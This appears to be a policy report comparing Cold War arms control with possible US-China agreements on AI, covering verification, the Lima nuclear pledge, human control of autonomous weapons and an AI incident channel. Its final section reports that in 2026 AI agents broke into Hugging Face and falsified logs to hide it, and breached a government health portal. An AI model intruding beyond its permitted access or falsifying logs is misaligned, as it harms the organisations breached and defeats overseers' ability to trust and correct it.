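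A number of inspections also meant little until the two sides agreed on what an inspection was. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". But their letter, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), describes an impasse because the Soviets wanted to fix the number before discussing the rules, while the West wanted to settle the rules first. For example, Khrushchev seemed to want to limit visits to earthquake zones, but Kennedy pointed out that a tremor outside those zones would be especially suspicious.

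A misunderstanding made compromise harder. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said in October 1962 that two to four inspections would be enough. When Khrushchev offered three and Kennedy refused, Moscow thought the Americans had rejected a concession they had asked for. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten, and his interpreter backed him. The magazine editor Norman Cousins, who visited Moscow that December, heard from a Soviet official that the leadership felt "hoodwinked" by the refusal, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*.

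Fear of espionage was probably the deeper obstacle. Thompson thought Khrushchev feared inspectors would locate his missiles but probably cared more about concealing "his relative weakness", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on their talks. Khrushchev later gave the same reason in his memoirs. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. The case is strong evidence for Coe and Vaynman's claim that a weaker state may refuse inspections even when it intends to comply.

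The two sides also considered sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", as a partial substitute for people. The Soviets offered three and the Americans wanted about ten. Secretary of State Dean Rusk doubted that the boxes could distinguish tests from earthquakes on their own. Engineers now propose sealed devices for AI data centres for much the same purpose. The same objection could apply to these devices if their readings were ambiguous.

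### How dropping underground tests produced a treaty

Atmospheric tests were much easier to detect than underground ones. American acoustic sensors picked up the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. A ban that covered only the atmosphere, outer space and the sea therefore needed no inspectors. The West proposed versions of this ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but the Soviets rejected them all, insisting that any ban cover underground tests too.

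Khrushchev changed course in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963, when he called for a ban in those three environments. On 15 July he told the American and British envoys that he was withdrawing his offer of two or three inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The envoys did not argue, and said their governments would have preferred a full ban but could accept the narrower one. The three countries agreed on a text ten days later, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

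The terms were close to those the Soviets had refused before, so something other than the terms must have led them to accept. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which had fallen out with Moscow and was building its own bomb. Cousins had been told that Khrushchev needed results to justify his policy of seeking agreements with the West. Kennedy's conciliatory speech in June also improved the atmosphere. Khrushchev also asked for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances but did not insist on it. A proposal can therefore have no zone of possible agreement one year and have one the next, even if neither side improves its offer.

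Moscow and Washington gave up little under the treaty. Both went on to test hundreds of weapons underground, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the arms race continue by making those tests routine. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had told Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The treaty did largely end the fallout from American and Soviet tests that had alarmed the public. But the two governments could agree partly because the treaty still allowed the underground tests, which mattered most to the arms race.

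Some underground tests also leaked radioactive gas across borders, which could breach the treaty. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the two governments had a "gentlemen's agreement" that let both avoid public criticism over these leaks. Both preferred a treaty with minor breaches to no treaty, so they had no reason to turn each leak into a crisis.

Chinese officials have reason to remember the 1963 treaty less fondly, and it is an awkward model for Americans to cite to Beijing because it was partly aimed at China. Kennedy wanted a test ban largely to stop or isolate China's nuclear program, and he told Harriman to ask about joint action against the program. Khrushchev did not take up the idea. Beijing saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy, tested its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. The episode also shows that a deal between two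 leading powers may do little to stop a determined third.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

The superpowers reached agreement more easily when they did not have to limit any weapon. Both had included better communications in their 1962 disarmament drafts, but the Soviets would not separate theirs from the rest of their program. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the United States proposed a link between the capitals that the two could adopt separately. They signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. Kennedy called it "a limited but practical step" in a statement that day (Kennedy, 1963).

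The hotline agreement made each government responsible for keeping its end working and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. It did not list the emergencies that would justify using the hotline, because the Americans thought that was unnecessary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean. The hotline was useful again in the 1973 war. The two sides modernized it three times.

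The hotline is a good precedent for an AI incident channel because it is useful even without trust, but it worked because both leaders wanted to use it. China did not take the American defence secretary's call in 2023, which suggests that getting leaders to use a line is harder than installing one. The hotline's use of written messages may be worth copying, because it gave each side time to consult before replying.

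The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with collisions and near misses between the two navies. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. That May, a Soviet bomber made several close passes over an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing everyone on the bomber. The Soviets accepted the proposal in November 1970. The main rules, as listed by the Federation of American Scientists, required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, banned simulated attacks and launching objects towards the other side's ships, and usually required three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Naval attachés exchanged information on incidents, and officers met each year to review them.

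*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents at sea between the American and Soviet navies fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Relations were also improving at the time, so the rules may not be the only reason. But the annual reviews continued after the détente of the 1970s ended and after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), American and Russian officers held one in Washington in July 2019. Two weeks later, the United States left its missile treaty with Moscow.

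Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, supports the Soviet agreement but opposes copying it with China. He argues that a similar agreement would raise the status of a Chinese navy much weaker than the Soviet one. That objection is less convincing now that China has the world's largest navy by number of ships, but his others remain stronger. Washington and Moscow both wanted freedom to sail anywhere, while Washington and Beijing disagree about what foreign navies may do near the Chinese coast. Also, most harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, which a deal between navies would not cover.

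An AI agreement could have a similar gap if it applied only to armies and government agencies, because companies build and run most of the advanced systems.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Satellites made it possible to limit weapons without letting inspectors in. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, after two and a half years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each side to two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Both sides had worked hard on ways to verify limits without access to each other's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons.

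The two governments limited launchers largely because they could count them. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. The interim agreement did not limit the number of warheads, and it allowed both sides to modernize their missiles. By then the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a separate target. The two governments had discussed banning such missiles in 1970 but failed to agree, partly over on-site inspection and partly because the United States was ahead and wanted to stay ahead.

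The American lead in multiple-warhead missiles lasted about five years. The Soviets then put multiple warheads on their own, often larger, missiles, and the American officials who had protected the lead came to see those Soviet missiles as a serious threat. Both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while the launcher limits held. A cap on AI training compute would similarly leave labs free to improve their algorithms. The episode also suggests that the leading country should consider what its lead will be worth once its rival has the same technology, not just what it gives up by stopping.

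Whether the Soviets complied is disputed. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists alleged violations, starting with new silos that American officials first thought might hold missiles. The Soviets said these were launch control centres, and the US government eventually accepted this. A large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was a real breach of the ABM Treaty. American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. In both cases the United States noticed the construction years before it could have changed the military balance, but it might have much less warning of a secret AI project.

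### The INF Treaty and its inspectors

The Soviets accepted extensive inspections 24 years after Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, almost 2,700 in total by 1991. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

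A total ban made the inspectors' work easier because any missile they found was a violation. Under a limit of 500 missiles, they would have had to count every one. A ban on a whole class of AI systems might have the same advantage if the class were easy to recognize, but a dangerous model is harder to recognize than a missile 16 metres long.

Gorbachev's openness mattered more than any new monitoring technology. He was trying to reduce military spending and saw less need for secrecy than his predecessors had. The Soviet Union had also achieved nuclear parity, so inspectors could no longer expose the kind of weakness Khrushchev had wanted to hide. China has shown no comparable change. The treaty therefore shows that a closed state can accept foreign inspectors, but it gives no reason to expect Beijing to do so soon.

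American attitudes also changed. Washington had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. When it seemed Moscow might agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, and Washington retreated to a narrower list of sites. American AI companies that favor inspections in principle might react similarly to a proposal for Chinese engineers to visit their data centres.

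### The Biological Weapons Convention

R Street Institute's main example of secret cheating is the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and helped to oversee it as one of three depositaries, while secretly building the largest biological weapons program in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

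This is the best historical evidence against signing a ban that nobody can check. The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, so a government with bad intentions risked little by signing. Such a government would also risk little by promising not to train dangerous AI models if there were no way to verify the promise.

The convention is weaker evidence that the United States loses by signing. Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, before the convention existed, because he thought the weapons had little military use for a nuclear power. The Soviet program was also much older than the convention and might have grown without it. American officials suspected a violation and raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak with Moscow in 1980, but they lacked proof and had no procedure for getting it. R Street's claim that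 the countries that complied never saw the cheating coming is therefore too strong.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

R Street cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a case in which a country openly left a treaty after its rivals had adapted to the limits. The treaty set the total battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. R Street argues that the treaty reorganized naval competition in Japan's favor. By the time Japan withdrew, the other navies had spent years planning around the limits.

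The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 is among the clearest historical examples of reservation points, the least each side will accept. Japan publicly demanded 70 percent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers learned from Tokyo's cables that it would accept 60 percent if it had to, so the American delegation held out for 60. A concession on a separate issue made this unequal ratio tolerable to Japan, which agreed after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

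The treaty held back a costly race in battleships for more than a decade. R Street blames it too much for later American weakness, since for years Congress did not pay for all the ships the treaty allowed. Congress authorized a fleet of full treaty size only in March 1934. Japan gave notice that December that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. A battleship took about four years to build, so the other powers had some time to respond, and the United States later built a far larger fleet than Japan's.

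Historians disagree about the treaty's effect. Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) credits the Washington settlement with easing tension because it combined limits on ships with political agreements about the Pacific, which the later naval conferences did not. Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) is closer to R Street's view and argues that naval limits restrained the democracies more than Japan. Both books suggest that ship limits could not survive once Japan had decided to dominate East Asia, but neither implies that naval talks were bound to fail.

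### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The American and Soviet governments owned the weapons they negotiated over. Private companies build most frontier AI, so the US and Chinese governments would each have to control firms that may have opposed the agreement. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because a private company owned the Utah plant where Soviet inspectors were stationed, and the US government made it cooperate. But that company built missiles for a single customer, while an AI company has millions of customers whose data an inspector might see.

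Commercial value is a bigger difference. Nobody sold products made by nuclear explosions, although the Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use bombs for public works, such as a new Panama canal. In 1963 it wanted a test ban to allow peaceful explosions. Critics said a country could disguise weapons tests as construction, and one White House official noted that a canal would need dozens or hundreds of blasts. The treaty made no exception for peaceful explosions in the environments it covered, and the United States gave up little because the projects were still speculative. Most uses of AI are peaceful, and stopping them would mean giving up far more. An AI agreement would therefore need to distinguish civilian from military work, which the test-ban negotiators were able to avoid.

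The Cuban missile crisis also frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev by bringing their countries close to nuclear war. No AI accident has similarly frightened both the American and Chinese leaders. The crisis helped to produce the hotline, but it did not resolve the disagreement over inspections. A serious AI accident might likewise make it easier for the US and China to agree on warnings and communication without making either more willing to open its data centres to inspectors.

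Talks at the pace of the Cold War would be too slow for AI. The test ban took almost five years, and the Incidents at Sea agreement took four from first proposal to signing. SALT I took two and a half years, but what counted as a missile silo did not change in that time. Even at Barnett's slowest rate of algorithmic progress, a compute threshold set at the start of two and a half years of talks would be about sixteen times too high by the end. An AI agreement would need a way to change its thresholds without a new round of negotiations.

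The United States and China know more about each other's AI than the United States and the Soviet Union knew about each other's weapons. In the late 1950s, Americans feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and Khrushchev encouraged the illusion. American and Chinese researchers today read each other's papers and can test each other's public models. Each side knows much less about the systems that the other's companies keep private. The earthquake error of 1959 suggests how much harm this lack of knowledge could do. If American officials based a demand on secret evidence about Chinese models, Chinese experts could not correct errors in that evidence.

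### China's nuclear build-up

Kimmel thinks China's current nuclear build-up is a closer parallel to AI than anything in the Cold War. In his view, China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits from behind. The Pentagon estimated that China had warheads numbering in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Beijing has long said that the United States and Russia, which have several thousand warheads each, should make deep cuts before it accepts any limits. It suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

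The Soviet record supports Kimmel's point. Moscow rejected inspections when it was weak and accepted limits on its missiles only when it had nearly caught up. If Beijing behaves the same way over AI, it will refuse a cap while it is behind in compute. American export controls would then delay the point when China is ready to negotiate one, although they might also strengthen the American position in the meantime.

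Japan in 1922 is a partial counterexample. It accepted a smaller navy because its leaders knew they could not win a shipbuilding race with the United States, and because they got something in return. If China came to believe that it could not catch up in AI, it might accept an unequal limit for similar reasons, but Chinese officials show no sign of believing this. The Japanese navy also resented the limit, which contributed to Japan's decision to withdraw from the treaty. An unequal limit on AI might therefore need to compensate China and set a date for revising the terms.

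Kimmel's parallel works better for limits than for other agreements, because China can refuse to discuss how many warheads it may have and still agree on ways to avoid using them by mistake. In November 2024, four months after suspending the nuclear talks, China joined the United States in the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It has also kept talking about AI in 2026 while adding to its arsenal.

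### Lessons for an AI agreement

The history of the test ban suggests preparing a narrower proposal before the main one fails. By August 1962, the United States and Britain had drafted a treaty that exempted underground tests, eleven months before Khrushchev was ready to accept one. An American delegation could arrive with a plan for monitored limits on AI training and a simpler plan that needed no inspectors. But the simpler plan may leave out the activity that matters most, as the 1963 treaty did by exempting underground tests.

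Imperfect verification can still be useful. Eisenhower's officials accepted in 1959 that their detection system would be "imperfect" and only needed to provide reasonable deterrence. The Senate held them to a stricter standard. An administration that reached an AI deal would probably face the same demand, and it would help if the administration explained early on how much undetected cheating the United States could tolerate.

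Parties to an arms agreement need a regular place to discuss ambiguous evidence. Under SALT I, officials could ask about a suspicious silo in private through a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. *SALT Treaties* says that both sides formally observed the main limits of a second agreement, SALT II, until 1986, even though the United States never ratified it. A similar commission would suit AI well, because unusual activity in a data centre will often have an innocent explanation.

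Kennedy also had to bargain with his own military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground, improved its means of detection and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. Staying ready cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the program in 1993. An AI pause might need a similar promise to keep American labs ready to restart quickly if China cheated. That would reassure skeptics in Washington and reduce China's gain from cheating. But if Chinese labs were equally ready, either country could abandon the pause faster, leaving the other less time to notice.

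## Agreements on military uses of AI

The promises on military AI that American and Chinese leaders have discussed so far would not require inspections or limit any weapons. Like the negotiators of the 1963 test ban, the leaders started with the measures that required each side to give up the least. Their first promise, about who decides to use nuclear weapons, is the only one on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

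### The Lima statement

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear pledge, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

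American officials had wanted such a pledge for more than a year. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed a global accord that would keep a human in every decision to use nuclear weapons (Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). China did not agree to one at Woodside that November. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests several reasons. The United States had already made the commitment on its own in 2022, so it offered China nothing new. Chinese officials may also have distrusted the idea because it came from Washington, and neither side could easily check compliance. The United States also put a similar commitment into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it by November so that more governments would sign.

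It is unclear why China changed its mind. When reporters asked, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Asia Financial describes months of American pressure. It also reports that the Geneva talks on AI probably did not cover nuclear decisions, which weakens the claim that those talks led to the agreement in Lima. Whatever the reason, China's refusal in 2023 did not mean that there were no terms both sides could accept.

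The United States gave up almost nothing by making the pledge. It had already made the 2022 commitment, and *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that a presidential memo of October 2024 had also barred the use of AI to get around launch procedures. China probably gave up little as well. Beijing says it would never use nuclear weapons first, and a country that plans only to retaliate has less need to launch within minutes. The Communist Party also guards its control of the army, which gives it its own reasons to keep launch decisions away from a machine. But the Pentagon expected China to hold more of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030, which could make a fast launch more valuable to China.

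The immediate benefit was also small, since Sullivan did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He saw a longer-term danger if two nuclear powers could not agree on anything about AI or nuclear risk, and he wanted to start with a simple principle. He also had no assurance that Trump's team would carry the agreement forward. Chinese scholars, at least, still treat it as a foundation. Sun Chenghao calls it a "clear red line" in the June 2026 Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues.

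### What Lima leaves out

The Lima pledge is narrower than the one the United States made alone in 2022, which requires a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The Lima pledge covers only the decision itself. A government could keep it while letting AI interpret radar data, judge whether an attack was under way and recommend targets, as long as a person gave the final order.

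The difference could matter a great deal in a crisis. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches that had not happened. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Petrov had no authority to order a launch, but he questioned the evidence before it reached the people who did. The Lima agreement would allow either government to replace an officer like him with software.

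Extending the pledge to everything that informs a nuclear decision would be much harder. Sun considers it unrealistic to ban AI completely from nuclear command, control and communications, and wants both governments to weigh the technology's possible benefits. In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University explains that a line would be hard to draw because AI enters at many points in a large system of people and machines, so controlling "the button" leaves most of the system untouched.

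Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear stability. Qi notes that AI could help the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then fear losing its weapons unless it used them quickly. A human would still decide whether to use them, but the Lima pledge does not reduce the pressure to launch early.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent described an understanding from the November 2026 Shenzhen meeting that goes beyond nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the meeting includes it, and his wording varied within a single interview. He first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should be "launched" without a human, The Straits Times reported.

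The first of these promises would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the second would exempt minor actions. The third would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice to machines.

According to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi spoke only about AI in general in the Chinese readout, so the readout does not settle which promise he accepted, if any. After the Lima meeting, by contrast, the Chinese summary included the nuclear pledge. Beijing is evidently willing to publish a military commitment once it has agreed on the wording, so its silence about this one suggests that Xi and Trump had not yet agreed on the wording.

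Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimal guardrails on AI, but when the interviewer asked what those would be, he said the two had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

Negotiators would first have to define "major". If they used the size of the operation, a commander could divide one attack by 500 drones into 500 small ones. If they used the number of people likely to die, they would miss small actions that could start wars. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship on the high seas because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer rechecked the report and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, retold the story as a warning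 about the American military. Boarding the wrong ship could cause a major crisis even though the operation itself is small. A definition based on whose forces are involved, and on whether they could respond with nuclear weapons, would cover such cases better than one based on size.

"Involved" is even harder to define. It could mean at least four things:

| What the person does | Cost in speed | Would both governments accept it? |
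|---|---|---|
| Orders the operation and sets its limits | Almost none | Probably |
| Watches and can call off attacks | Small while communications work | Perhaps |
| Approves each attack | Large | Unlikely for drones and air defence |
| Approves each attack with enough time and evidence to refuse | Very large | Perhaps for rare, planned strikes |

Both governments could accept the loosest of these readings of the Shenzhen understanding, because their forces already work that way. Each would probably prefer no agreement to one based on the strictest reading. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to the news site ChinaTechNews.com. The governments could use such exchanges to find out which reading each has in mind.

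### An officer with seconds to decide

A person can approve every attack and still have almost no influence over them. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew were involved in the decision to fire, but a British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

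Human review becomes less reliable as an AI system recommends more strikes. Suppose a system recommends 60 strikes an hour, three of them wrong, and one officer reviews them all. She has one minute for each, and if she catches a third of the errors at that speed, two wrong strikes go ahead every hour. With five minutes for each, she might catch nearly all the errors, but she could review only 12 strikes an hour, and an enemy that did not wait for approval could attack five times as often.

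Experts in both countries worry about this pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could depend on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments specify which decisions people must make. Qi fears that a fast, automated battlefield could "seduce" commanders into escalating an isolated incident. Liao also points out that researchers have produced few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officials could develop such scenarios together without revealing how their weapons work.

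A useful rule would have to require an officer's approval and specify the conditions under which it is given. The rule could guarantee the officer a minimum time to decide, some evidence that did not come from the same AI system, and the right to refuse without punishment. Air defence would need an exception. A missile flying just above the sea at 700 metres a second, first visible 30 kilometres away, reaches a ship in about 43 seconds, and neither navy would agree to spend most of that time waiting for approval. An attack on a command bunker takes hours or days to plan, so a ten-minute review would barely delay it.

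### Why neither military wants limits on autonomous weapons

Both militaries are moving towards machines that act faster and with less supervision. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make American forces "AI-first". On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The command will have some of the powers of a separate military service, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each existing service will also set up its own component.

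The command does not exist yet and is due to be created about a year after its announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until then, an interim effort called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Hegseth wants the command largely because of the war in Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). He wants to add large numbers of cheap weapons to the expensive ones the United States already has.

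A force with 10,000 drones cannot give each one an attentive operator, so it is hard for humans to approve every attack. A drone that needs permission to attack is also useless if an enemy jams its radio link. An agreement that required human approval would therefore take away much of what Hegseth wants the new command to provide.

China has similar ambitions. Xi has called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, which are to complete their basic modernization by 2035. Liao says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an adversary does. Qi thinks neither government is likely to make concessions over military AI, and that both could "win the race but lose security". He considers the problem worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which each side arms only to protect what it has, because both governments hope AI will change the balance in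 their favor.

A deal could be attractive to both countries and still fail. Suppose each military gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval, but only 4 if neither waits, because of accidents and escalation. If only one waits, it gets 1 and its faster rival gets 8. In this prisoner's dilemma, restraint is rational only if a cheater faces at least an even chance that its rival will notice in time and stop waiting too. The real chance is probably far lower because military software is so hard to observe.

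The game becomes a stag hunt if a weapon is dangerous to its owner. The payoff from acting alone might then be only 5, because the weapon might start a war its owner did not want. Drones that hunt tanks probably do not fit this case, but AI control of nuclear launch probably does, which helps explain why Biden and Xi could agree without inspections that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

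The two governments have preferred rules that each interprets for itself. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. It does not require a person to approve every attack. A separate American declaration on responsible military AI is not binding. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and soldiers' own skills as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them, Frudd reports.

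China has asked for rules through the United Nations and published papers calling for military AI that is safe, reliable and under human control. In a 2022 proposal to UN talks, it defined unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few existing weapons have all five. The United States and China could probably agree to ban weapons that their own operators cannot stop, since no commander wants such a weapon, but the ban would barely change either country's current plans.

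### Are promises worth making if nobody can check them?

One objection to such promises is that they restrain only governments that keep them. If China secretly let an AI system choose targets, the United States would probably learn of it only in a war. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and secretly ran a program to develop them anyway. A promise could even do harm if American commanders slowed their own systems because they believed China had done the same.

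Defenders of these promises answer that the promises also influence the government that makes them. A stated rule gives an officer grounds to reject a design or refuse an order to remove a safeguard. It also gives the other government something specific to ask about when it sees a worrying exercise or purchase. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), republished seven months before Lima, argued that agreements on human control of nuclear weapons could lead to a wider norm. According to Lawfare, unilateral rules and cooperation in small groups are likely to do more than binding treaties, at least until a crisis changes governments' minds.

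This answer is persuasive for nuclear launch, where a government gains little by breaking its word. It is much weaker for autonomous weapons, where the temptation to cheat is strong and a side that kept its word could lose battles. There is also little evidence that the Lima pledge changed either country's procedures. The American rules predate it, and China does not appear to have published an order putting it into effect. If Beijing published one, even in outline, Washington would have better reason to think the pledge had influenced the Chinese military.

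Until then, each government can protect itself by promising only what it would be willing to do anyway. Such promises are still useful if they make its conduct easier for the other government to predict.

### Extending the nuclear principle

One of Sun's two proposals for building on Lima is to bring in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and then take the principle to the United Nations. Britain and France should be easy to persuade, since they had already joined the United States in a broader commitment. Russia is harder to persuade because it inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership, and it may not want to discuss how much of that system is automatic. When Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen and signed a declaration that dealt partly with nuclear risk, the three leaders missed a good opportunity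 to repeat the Lima pledge.

Sun also proposes applying the principle to more "strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He does not list these systems, but suggests that Track 2 dialogues begin by defining them. Attacks on the other country's nuclear forces, command centres and early-warning satellites would be good candidates. Governments plan such attacks in advance, so requiring a human decision would add little delay, and a mistaken attack could bring nuclear retaliation. Missile defence would be a poor candidate because it depends on quick reactions.

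He also suggests dividing nuclear operations into steps and looking for the risks in each. This could fill the gap that Lima left around early warning. For example, the two governments might agree not to treat an AI system's warning of an attack as confirmed until people had checked it against a separate source. AI could still help spot missiles sooner, which would give those people more time.

Sun advises against rushing into detailed military talks because nuclear systems are so secret and trust is so low. Qi wants to go further and give military AI the same standing in security talks as nuclear weapons. The current dialogue is poorly suited to either plan. Bessent and He Lifeng can trade concessions on chips for concessions on tariffs, but neither commands nuclear forces, and they would need officers from both militaries to join the talks to agree on what a human must do before a nuclear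 launch.

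## Agreements on accidents, misuse and model testing

The two governments would give up very little by warning each other about AI accidents, keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals and terrorists, or comparing how they test new models, because none of these steps would limit what a laboratory may build. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, discusses the incident channel of September 2026 as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel has no enforcement or verification and does not change the balance of AI power. The White House wants to keep the talks modest. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue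 and incident channel*.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. In the best-known case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

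If the same agents had entered a Chinese government system, investigators there would have found an intruder from the United States that had covered its tracks, as they would expect of a spy. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such a break-in was not deliberate. The Center for American Progress thinks the shock of these incidents made leaders in both countries more willing to talk, although Trump and Xi had already agreed to a dialogue in May.

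### What counts as an incident

Each government described the channel in a single sentence in September, and the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Bessent has since said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The idea officials discussed in New York may have been broader. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that it could cover rogue AI anywhere in the world and any action by an autonomous system that the other country might mistake for an attack.

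Experts who spoke to VOA suggested narrower triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one to be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice matters a good deal:

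| Trigger | Hugging Face | Australian portal | A break-in at a Chinese bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters systems in either country without permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not | Only if the bank lost money or had to close |
| Rogue AI anywhere, or anything that resembles an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

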